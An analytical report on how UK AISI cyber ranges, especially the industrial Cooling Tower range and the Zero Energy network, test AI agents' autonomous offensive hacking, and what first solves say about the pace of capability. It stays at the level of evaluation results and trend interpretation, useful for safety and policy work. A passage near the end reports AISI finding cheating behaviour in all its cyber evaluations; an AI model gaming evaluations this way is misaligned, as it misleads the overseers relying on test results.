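# Industrial control system cyber ranges as tests of AI agents, and what a first solve says about the pace of offensive capability

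## Industrial control systems, cyber ranges and the meaning of a first solve

An industrial control system (ICS) cyber range is a closed simulation of the computer networks that run a plant, where someone can attempt a long attack without harming anyone. Governments have trained human defenders on them for years. Evaluators now also use them to test AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and act on the results over many steps. The test is whether an agent can carry an attack from a foothold in a company's office computers through to the equipment that pumps, heats or cools.

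In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, reported the first completion of its own industrial range, Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Whether this means offensive AI has entered a new era depends partly on what an agent has to do to finish such a range, and partly on what "new era" means, because people use the phrase for at least three different things.

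### How a plant network is layered

Industrial control systems are a type of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or moves physical equipment. Information technology (IT), by contrast, handles data. The US standards body NIST also counts building automation and transport systems as OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

The basic unit of a plant is the control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the water temperature in a cooling circuit, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends an instruction to an actuator such as a valve or a pump motor. The loop repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer dedicated to this one job. Human operators can watch the process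 and change set points on a screen called a human-machine interface. Where equipment is spread over long distances, as on a pipeline or a power grid, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers the readings in one control centre and sends commands back.

Engineers commonly sort all of this into the numbered levels of the Purdue model. LMU's teaching notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), place sensors and actuators at Level 0, controllers at Level 1, and SCADA systems and operator screens at Level 2. Level 3 holds the systems that manage plant-wide operations, including the historian, a database of past readings. A buffer zone separates Level 3 from the ordinary business computers at Levels 4 and 5. NIST advises operators to set their firewalls to allow traffic only between neighbouring levels, so an office machine at Level 4 should have no direct path to anything at Level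 2 or below. Some sites go further and install a gateway that lets traffic through in only one direction.

Early plants had less need for these boundaries because their control systems stood alone and ran on specialised hardware. Owners later connected the systems to company networks for business data and remote access, which removed much of that isolation. An intruder who starts from a modern plant's office computers may well find a route to the controllers, though in a well-built network that route crosses several guarded boundaries.

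### Why reaching a controller is not enough

An intruder who can send instructions to a controller may be able to move a valve. To do damage with the valve, the intruder has to know what it does, which position would harm the equipment behind it, and how the plant's protective systems will respond. Designers usually make equipment return to a safe state when something unexpected happens, so a clumsy intervention may only cause a shutdown.

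*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an attack of this kind into two stages. In Stage 1, which looks like ordinary espionage, the attackers enter the network, stay there, and collect information about the plant and its engineering. In Stage 2, they use that information to develop a capability tailored to one installation. They must then test it on similar or identical systems, which can mean acquiring physical equipment, before they deliver it. Assante and Lee expected only brazen attackers to experiment on the live plant, so most of the development and testing happens out of the defenders' sight, and a long gap may separate the two stages. They also judged that disrupting a control system is much easier than manipulating the process in a designed way, which is necessary for reliable physical destruction.

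The December 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid, which cut off 225,000 customers for several hours, gives some idea of the effort involved. E-ISAC, a US electricity-industry centre, and SANS, a security training body, investigated it jointly in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). According to Hunton's summary of the findings, *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, the attackers began studying the utility's systems unnoticed about six months beforehand, then launched a coordinated series of attacks within 30 minutes of one another. Engineers restored power in six hours by driving to the substations and operating them by hand, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025), and the distribution companies were still operating them by hand more than two months later. The grid itself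 was not heavily damaged.

After six months of preparation, the attackers therefore achieved a disruption, at the easier end of Assante and Lee's scale. Learning a grid may take less time than that, since they may have spent some of the six months being cautious or waiting for a particular date. Still, Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues from incidents in the second quarter of 2026 that few real attackers understand the industrial processes they target.

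The meaning of a range result depends partly on whether the last step requires the agent to work out how the process behaves or only to reach the right machine. A simulation can also remove the problem of testing an attack without being detected. The agent may be able to try something, watch the simulated plant respond and try again, which would give a real attacker away.

### How a range differs from a capture-the-flag task

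Most tests of hacking ability, for people and for models, are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). Each is a self-contained puzzle in which the solver finds a weakness in the target, uses it, and retrieves a hidden string of text, the flag, as proof. CTFs are easy to score and to repeat in large numbers. But according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, even expert-level CTFs test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

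A cyber range consists of several hosts (individual computers) on connected network segments, and what the agent finds on one host lets it reach the next. The agent has to plan, remember what it has learned, and recognize and back out of dead ends over a long period. AISI says its ranges measure whether a model can sustain planning and execution from end to end, which a collection of separate puzzles cannot establish.

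AISI's ranges, however, give the agent a foothold inside the network from the start. In Assante and Lee's terms, the test begins partway through Stage 1, with the research on the target and the first intrusion already done. The ranges that AISI had reported on by May 2026 also had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would trigger alarms in a real company.

Evaluators can score a range by counting the steps an agent completes or by counting only the attempts that reach the end. In one range in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, nine flags mark the stages of a single attack. When AISI tested the first three flags in isolation, it found that models were getting better at the easiest but rarely managed the other two. Counting steps or flags shows this gradual progress, while a count of full completions would stay at zero.

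The two scores can also change at very different rates. Suppose a hypothetical range has ten steps, and a model has the same independent chance of clearing each one. At 70 per cent per step, it finishes the range in about 3 per cent of attempts. At 80 per cent it finishes in 11 per cent, and at 90 per cent in 35 per cent. A moderate improvement per step can therefore make a range that looked unsolvable one that the model completes about a third of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent. Often one hard step blocks all the later ones, which makes the effect even sharper, because a model that clears that step may complete the rest.

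A first solve is the first recorded run in which any AI model completes a range from start to finish. It concerns the second kind of score, and it depends on the test conditions. AISI capped each range attempt at 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and expected performance to keep improving beyond that cap. With a larger budget or more attempts, the first solve of a given range might have come earlier and from a different model.

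### Why evaluators build industrial ranges

A range that simulates an ordinary company network is presumably cheaper to build than one that also includes an industrial plant. The main argument for adding the plant is the harm that an attack on a real one could cause. NIST's list of OT incidents includes interference with safety systems, which could endanger human life. Failures can also spread, since pipelines and water treatment depend on electricity and a fault in the control of a power grid can stop either.

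The skills also differ, because OT often runs on operating systems and applications that IT staff rarely see. Assante and Lee observed that knocking a service offline can be very serious for an office, but that manipulation of the sensors or the process is more disturbing in a plant because it can defeat the systems that protect people. Good results on office networks are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would succeed or fail in a plant.

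A range that covers both the office side (IT) and the plant side (OT) also tests whether an agent can find and use the route between them. However, a failure on such a range is hard to interpret. An earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, and AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness in OT, because the model had got stuck in the IT sections. A completed run shows that the agent got through both sides, though how much OT skill it demonstrates still depends on how demanding the plant side is.

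Finally, governments want warning, and AISI says it tracks the rate of progress to help them prepare. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the gap between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can practically use it. That gap matters more for industry than for offices. Plant equipment stays in service for a long time, some of it runs almost without pause, and operators have to test security updates before installing them, so a waterworks could need more warning than an office does.

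People were training in ICS security and cyber defence before AI agents were tested on cyber ranges. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, gave its first ICS security course in 2007, according to its *Cyber escape rooms*. The CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, has held the annual Locked Shields exercise since 2010. SecurityWeek reports that four nations and 60 people took part that first year. In the 2026 edition, more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, in 16 teams, face about 8,000 attacks over two days, according to the CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026).

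Some of the equipment they defended was physical. The SANS Institute, the training body that took part in the Ukraine analysis, built a power generation system for the exercise from 69 physical industrial control assets and 99 virtual machines, and connected it to the CCDCOE's existing transmission system. When one team's generator failed, the power shortage spread to its neighbours. Staff had to reset everything overnight and restore each component to a verified state. This work helps explain why a simulation is better suited to a test that needs many identical attempts, such as AISI's ten.

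Locked Shields tests defenders, who succeed by keeping the power on during an attack, as Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* reported beforehand. AISI's ranges test an attacker that faces no defenders. An attack that would count as a full completion on a range may do little harm to a plant whose operators can keep it running through a successful intrusion, or take over by hand as the Ukrainian engineers did.

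### Three meanings of a new era

Suppose evaluators test the best available model every six months and estimate the longest attack it can carry out, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In the invented figures below, the length doubles at every reading in the first column of results. The other two columns match it up to the fourth reading and then diverge from it.

| Reading | Old trend continues | Level shift | Change of slope |
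|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 7 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
| 8 | 128 | 256 | 2,048 |

A level shift is a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old rate. From the fifth reading onwards, the model in that column can handle attacks twice as long as the old trend would predict, so anyone planning defences loses six months, but only once. In a change of slope, the rate itself changes, so the length of attack the model can handle now doubles every three months. By the eighth reading it is sixteen times what the old trend would predict, a level the old trend would have taken another two years to reach, and the gap is still widening.

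The two columns show the same number at the fifth reading, so that reading alone cannot distinguish a level shift from a change of slope. The two differ only in later readings. With perfect measurements, one more reading would be enough to tell them apart. Real estimates have errors, so it takes several more, all made under the same conditions. Otherwise, the effect of a larger token budget could be mistaken for faster progress. AISI was in this position in May 2026, when it wrote that its two newest models might be an "isolated break from existing rates of progress" or part of a new, faster trend.

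A change of practical regime is a point after which attackers can do, or defenders must do, something materially different. It need not appear in the numbers at all. If the easiest target worth attacking would take an expert 10 hours, the model passes that mark between the fourth and fifth readings in the column where the old trend continues. A kind of attack that used to need a skilled person then no longer does, although the curve has not bent. The trend can also steepen without a change of regime. If every target that matters would take an expert 5,000 hours, even the steepest column in the table has not reached one by the eighth reading.

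Judging whether a regime has changed requires evidence from outside the test, because more readings of the same curve would not settle the question. The relevant evidence is how well real targets are defended, who can get access to the model and what an attempt costs them, whether attacks in the field look different, and whether plant operators have had to change what they do. AISI made a limited claim of regime change in its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, which described a regime in which attackers can direct models against poorly defended systems. It concluded that its own tests would have to include defences from then on.

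If a range takes an expert 10 hours, and a model completes it as soon as the model's figure in the table passes 10, the first solve comes at the fifth reading whether the old trend continues, its level shifts or its slope changes.

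## Simulated plant attack: the record of AISI's Cooling Tower range

Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step industrial attack, and few attempts by models are on record. Two leading models failed in April, a newer version of one of them succeeded in May, and in June AISI reported that a successor had failed. How much the May success has to do with industrial equipment depends largely on where the failed attempts stopped.

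### The set-up

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the later model Claude Mythos 5, includes a statement in which AISI describes how its ranges work. The agent has to reach a defined end state, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. The builders include kinds of weakness that are common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords.

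Cooling Tower's builders included a route to the end. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, lists such an "intentional attack path" among the differences between a real network and The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The same difference applies to Cooling Tower. Someone who breaks into a real plant does not know whether any route leads to the controllers, and may spend a long time finding out that none does.

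AISI records detections on its ranges, but nobody acts on them. Those records could show at which step a security team would have noticed the intruder. AISI's two posts on Mythos Preview do not include them, so the completed runs may have triggered few detections or very many.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models. Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that ratio, a full-length attempt would cost about $425, and with three completions in ten attempts, each completion would cost about $1,400. The estimate is rough because an attempt need not use its whole budget, but if it is close, the price would deter few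 attackers who had access to the model.

The number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, but failed Cooling Tower, which has seven.

### Two failures and a completion

AISI published that first test of Mythos Preview in April 2026, after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The version in that test got stuck in the IT sections of Cooling Tower.

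OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came next and also failed to complete the range. Willison (2026) listed AISI's post about the model on 30 April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it failed at the IT steps that come before the control system. No model had completed the range by then, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reported.

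GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level security puzzles, which are separate from the range, and the early Mythos Preview solved 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The two models come from different developers but apparently stopped in the same part of the range, which makes it less likely that the obstacle was a quirk of one model.

Two weeks later, on 13 May, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The model was a newer checkpoint (a version saved at a different point in training) than the one tested earlier, and AISI had received it after publishing its April post.

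Both tests were capped at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget does not explain the difference. AISI concluded that its estimate of the frontier can change with later versions of the same model, even without a new release. The name "Mythos Preview" alone does not distinguish the version that failed the range from the one that solved it.

### The results since May

The next result came on 9 June, in the statement Anthropic published. AISI had tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5, and none solved Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview was still the only model that had. Yet on Anthropic's own tests of hacking skill, Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview.

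This apparent step back has several possible explanations. AISI had early checkpoints of Mythos 5, and the finished model might have done better, since an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview had failed as well. Chance could account for some of the difference, because a success rate from ten attempts is imprecise. Its role is hard to judge, since AISI did not say how many attempts it made with Mythos 5 on Cooling Tower. Mythos 5 may also have been weaker at whatever this range requires.

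Later tests add little to the record on Cooling Tower. In July AISI reported on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose parameters anyone can download. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI described the two models' results on its other ranges as broadly consistent with their results on The Last Ones, but gave no separate figure for Cooling Tower. In the same month, AISI and CAISI tested another model, Kimi K3, and reported results only for The Last Ones.

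No post title on AISI's blog as of 26 October 2026 announces another Cooling Tower result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December two newer OpenAI models broke into a better-defended company network called Zero Energy, but it gives no Cooling Tower figure. Later models may have completed the range without any announcement, or AISI may have stopped running it. A result could also appear in a developer's system card, as the one for Mythos 5 does. The only known completions are still the three runs by a single checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

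### IT skill, plant skill or both

If we simplify the range to an IT part followed by a plant part, a model's solve rate is its chance of getting through the IT part multiplied by its chance of then getting through the plant part. The newer checkpoint's 30 per cent solve rate could equally come from 30 per cent on the IT part and 100 per cent on the plant part, the reverse, or about 55 per cent on each.

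The early checkpoint and GPT-5.5 apparently got stuck in the IT part, so they may have been as good at attacking the plant's control systems as the checkpoint that later succeeded. The completed runs show that the newer checkpoint was skilled enough to attack this simulated plant, but they are not evidence that it had become better at this since the earlier version. The rise from no completions to three could have come entirely from better performance in the IT part.

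It is less clear what kind of IT skill was missing. The early checkpoint had completed The Last Ones, which simulates a company network with no plant attached, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it could carry out a long intrusion. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, which fits a general improvement in IT skill. But Mythos 5 also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and it failed on Cooling Tower. Unless that failure was bad luck, Cooling Tower requires something that The Last Ones does not, and that requirement could be in either part of the range.

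The Mythos 5 result also casts doubt on the simple division into an IT part and a plant part. AISI wrote that the model "completed two operational technology milestones, but none of the other five". If these seven milestones are the range's seven steps, Mythos 5 completed two on the plant side without completing the IT steps that had stopped the earlier models. In that case, an agent could make some progress in the plant before finishing the IT steps, and a lack of IT skill may still have kept Mythos 5 from completing the range.

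The sentence could also mean that all seven milestones belong to the plant side. Mythos 5 would then have got through the IT part and failed in the plant, and plant skill would be the main obstacle for at least one strong model. The matching numbers suggest that the milestones are the seven steps, but do not prove it. AISI said that the model had made only limited progress, and it drew no strong conclusion about the model's ability to attack operational technology.

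In its study of open-weight models, AISI cautioned that a model's path through a range does not show why it stalled. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may have been unable to keep a long plan going. If the early checkpoint was losing track of its plan in the IT sections, a version that was better at long tasks in general could have finished the range without knowing anything new about computer security.

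AISI published an average step count for the early checkpoint on The Last Ones, 22 of 32, but only the number of completions for the newer checkpoint on Cooling Tower. Three of the ten Cooling Tower attempts completed all seven steps. The other seven attempts could each have completed from zero to six, so the average over all ten is somewhere between 2.1 and 6.3 steps.

An average near 2.1 would mean that the failed runs hardly got started, as one would expect if a single early step decided the outcome. An average near 6.3 would mean that they nearly finished, which would suggest that the industrial side is the main remaining difficulty if the last steps are in the plant. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security tests into one index in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), but left out the Cooling Tower solve because it had no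 average to enter.

AISI could test a model's skill at attacking the plant more directly by starting some attempts inside the plant network, much as it tested individual stages of another range separately. It reports no such runs on Cooling Tower in its posts on Mythos Preview. If the early checkpoint did as well as the newer one when started inside the plant network, the improvement would be entirely in the IT part of the attack.

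### What the completed runs leave open

AISI has been more cautious about industrial plants than about company networks. It concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview can attack small company networks with weak security once someone has given it access, but it did not draw a matching conclusion about industrial sites from the Cooling Tower solve. AISI closes its May post by warning that the evidence does not show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems.

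A completed run also shows only that the agent reached the end state, not that it took the route the builders intended. In July AISI announced that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Help Net Security also reports that a configuration mistake in the Zero Energy range let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. When an agent skips stages in this way, its success is weaker evidence that it could carry out the whole attack.

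AISI's May post does not mention either problem in the three Cooling Tower runs, but it also does not describe the runs step by step, so an outsider cannot check which route the agent took. The route matters more here than on an office-only range, because if an agent could reach the end state by an easier path that bypassed most of the plant's controls, completing the range would reveal little about its industrial skill.

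Digital Watch notes in its account of the GPT-5.5 evaluation that such controlled tests do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get. In May, the only model known to have completed the range was Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited it to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder, so most potential attackers could not simply sign up for it.

### One event, several dates

The model that achieved the first solve is older than the solve's usual date of May, when AISI published it. Epoch AI credits the 3 completions in 10 attempts to the "April" version of Mythos Preview, which it distinguishes from a weaker "early" version taken from an internal checkpoint. Anthropic had made the April version available on 7 April to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for letting selected organisations use the model to secure important software.

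If Epoch AI is right, the event has at least four dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 7 April, exact day not public | Anthropic trains the checkpoint |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing partners get access to it |
| Between AISI's April post and 13 May | AISI receives the checkpoint and runs the ten attempts |
| 13 May | AISI publishes the first solve |

The identification is probably correct, though AISI's post calls the checkpoint only "newer" and does not say when Anthropic's partners received it. The Decoder also reports that the checkpoint that solved the range went to partners, but gives no date. If Anthropic switched its partners to the newer checkpoint after 7 April, they gained the ability later than that date.

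When the press reported on GPT-5.5 at the end of April, no model had completed Cooling Tower in AISI's published tests. By Epoch AI's dating, however, Anthropic's partners had already had access for more than three weeks to a model version that later completed the range.

Anthropic had both Mythos Preview checkpoints by 7 April, so the failure AISI posted in April and the success it posted in May do not show that the model improved that much in a month. The changes between the checkpoints were made earlier, over a period that neither Anthropic nor AISI has made public and that may have been a few weeks of training or much longer. The interval between the posts mostly reflects when AISI got access to each version and how long it took to test and write up.

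A five-week error matters more here than it would for many purposes. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and five weeks is about a quarter of that time. A plot of first solves over time should at least use the same kind of date for every model. If it uses the release date for one result and the publication date for another, the curve can appear to bend because of the dates alone.

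The right date depends on its purpose. The best date for measuring how fast developers are improving their models would be when Anthropic finished training the checkpoint, but that date is not public. For a waterworks outside Project Glasswing, 13 May matters more, because that was the first public notice that any model could complete this simulated attack. The waterworks would also want to know when people outside a vetted group could first use a model with the same ability, but the record has no date for that. GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, had failed the range, and AISI has given no separate Cooling Tower figure for any downloadable model.

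## Simulated company networks: two other first solves for comparison

Three completed runs on one industrial range give little basis for generalising. AISI has also tested models on simulated company networks with no plant attached, and two of these, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, have each been solved by more than one model. The two first solves looked quite different. On The Last Ones, the best earlier model had already got halfway, and the first model to finish did so in 3 of 10 attempts. On Zero Energy, a harder network, an older OpenAI model had failed every time before its two successors solved it on every attempt. Whether a first solve on an industrial range is likely to resemble one or the other depends on why they differed.

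### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company with weak defences, from initial reconnaissance to complete control of the network. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a person 20 hours.

The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which made the first solve in April 2026, completed an average of 22 steps over its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and did not finish any of its ten attempts.

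Most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three runs that Mythos Preview completed. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three completed runs account for 96 of those, which leaves 124 for the seven failures, or just under 18 each. On average, the failed runs got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6 did.

This would be likely if a hard stretch near the middle of the range stopped most runs, and an agent that got through it could usually continue to the end. The averages can't confirm this explanation because they don't show where each run stopped. Seven failures spread evenly between step 5 and step 30 would give much the same average.

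Comparisons with older models are less controlled. AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten attempts each at the full budget of 100 million tokens. Four other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, got five attempts at that budget, and two of the oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, never got more than 10 million tokens. Models kept making progress as their budgets grew, so unless all are compared at 10 million tokens, part of the gap between the oldest and the newest comes from the budget.

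Within weeks, a second developer's model, GPT-5.5, also finished the range. AISI lists it as the second model to solve one of its simulations from end to end. Its first published score was 2 of 10 attempts, but *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an account from mid-May, gives 3 of 10. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks attacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. That would help explain why two companies' models solved the range at nearly the same time.

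The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview then raised the best score to 6 of 10. In AISI's published results, three model versions finished the range within about five weeks, though Anthropic probably had both Mythos checkpoints from the start of that period.

### Zero Energy

After April, AISI began building the better-defended ranges it had called for, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes results from the hardest of these ranges so far.

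Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has three separately administered parts, for general business, network management and research. Its defences include a computer reserved for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that automatically guards individual machines. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research part.

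Unlike The Last Ones, this range has no route that its builders planted. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI gave the agents only the objective. The objection to Cooling Tower's built-in route therefore doesn't apply to this range.

AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, but two of the three it tested did.

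| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts. Help Net Security gives the medians and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

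Much of the press coverage gave the time as five hours, including Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That was the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The typical run took about three times as long. Several reports also compared the five hours with the five months spent building the network. That comparison means little, since building a network takes a long time whether or not it is hard to break into.

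AISI says in its introduction that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but not how many attempts it made. A model with a one-in-four chance of success would fail three times in a row 42 per cent of the time, but twelve times in a row only 3 per cent. One could therefore be fairly sure that Sol was far behind its successors if it had failed twelve times, but not if it had failed only three.

At $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical solve cost about an eighth of the rough $1,400 estimated above for each completion of Cooling Tower.

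The agents also behaved in ways AISI had not seen on any earlier range. According to its technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Some of this difference may come from the range, because an agent following a planted chain of known weaknesses has less need to do research. But Sol failed on the same network, so the models must account for at least part of the difference.

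### How the range differed from a real network

AISI disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so a member of the public would not get the same results. Protective software was running on individual machines, but nobody watched the network or responded to alarms. One group of Windows protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The machines lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

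Other conditions may have made the task harder than it would be in a real company. The models had no internet access, and the network had no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that a working business accumulates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It is hard to say whether these differences helped the attacker or the defender. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported. It thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the agent could all have improved the results.

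The most awkward limitation is the router misconfiguration mentioned earlier, which let the agents reach the protected internal systems directly, though without login details. AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise". According to Mathur, the next version will isolate parts of the network more strongly and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

The floor therefore applies only to what the models can do once they are inside. The 23 successes out of 23 may overstate the agents' ability to break into a hardened company from outside, because they could skip the first stage.

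The mistake also weakens the claim that nobody had left a way in. The NCSC found no complete route in the design, but the network the models attacked was more open than the design. It is unclear whether the models would have got through the intended version. But real networks contain such mistakes too. According to Diario TI, this one got past AISI's own review, even though specialists were trying to build a secure network.

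Industrial plants rely on guarded boundaries between the office and the controllers. In Zero Energy, the error left such a boundary open from the start, so the 23 successes provide little evidence of whether these models can cross a working one. That evidence would have been some of the most useful for industrial sites.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside AISI's results. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation today. He also said it was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

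Haigh's case for urgency rests largely on the possibility that Zero Energy, the simulated network, is more secure than many live company networks. If so, a model that can only just break into it could find many real ones easier. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. His estimate draws on evidence from outside the test, namely the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, and nobody has tested those company networks in this way.

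Diario TI reports that Haigh expected such attacks to be detectable but warned that detection helps only if defenders react in time. Even GPT-6 Astra's median run time of 42.6 hours fits between Friday evening and Monday morning. A company that monitors its network around the clock would have many chances to interrupt such an attack, but if staff read the alarms only on Monday, the attack might already be over.

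He also expected downloadable models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, citing AISI's finding that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months. Astra was released in mid-November, so that lag would end between mid-March and mid-May. However, AISI had warned in July that the lag it measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Astra result is a later jump, so spring 2027 is better read as an early possibility than as a forecast.

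The NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also told them to remove unnecessary internet connections, fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours instead of days, watch continuously for intruders, and practise isolating and restoring systems. Haigh acknowledged that this was all familiar advice but said it was now more urgent.

The claim is that conditions have changed in practice. But plants can follow only part of the advice, because operators who must test every update before installing it can seldom patch a controller within hours.

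### Why one range gave more warning than the other

Observers could see Opus 4.6 reach the halfway point of The Last Ones before any model finished it. Zero Energy gave no comparable signal, partly because it has no planted route with steps for evaluators to count. They can still note which machines an agent reached, but they have no agreed measure of how far it was from the goal. AISI's headline results for Zero Energy count only completions, so they do not show how close Sol came.

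AISI also tested more model versions on The Last Ones than on Zero Energy. If it had tested several checkpoints between Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, some might have succeeded in a third or half of their attempts, as the two versions of Mythos Preview did on the easier range. But both Astra models could already solve Zero Energy when it was ready. Diario TI dates Sol to July and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November. The ability to solve Zero Energy therefore appeared between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but the date of the first solve depended on when AISI finished building the range.

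The absence of defenders could also have made the change sharper. Suppose an attack depends on one hard step, and the agent can keep trying it without being removed from the network. If each try is independent, the chance of succeeding at least once grows quickly with the number of tries.

| Chance of success at each try | Chance of getting through in 40 tries | Chance of getting through in 5 tries |
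|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 33% | 5% |
| 10% | 99% | 41% |

With 40 tries, a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per try looks incapable, while one with a 10 per cent chance looks almost infallible. If a security team removed the agent after five tries, the better model would succeed less than half the time. Real tries are not independent, since an agent learns from its failures or repeats them. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third of the median time, as one would expect if the agents were searching for a way in and sometimes found it early. Success in every run could therefore depend a good deal on being allowed to fail many times within each run.

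Tests with graded scores show a less abrupt change between the same generations of models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several sets of tasks. It reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks, rose from 27 to 59 per cent. On FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on tasks labelled easy, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite".

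These are large gains, roughly a doubling on most measures, but far short of a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. Sol was also far from helpless at this kind of work, which makes it more plausible that it failed on Zero Energy because of a few hard points. Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so human labels of difficulty are evidently only a rough guide to what a model will find difficult, as the number of steps was for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

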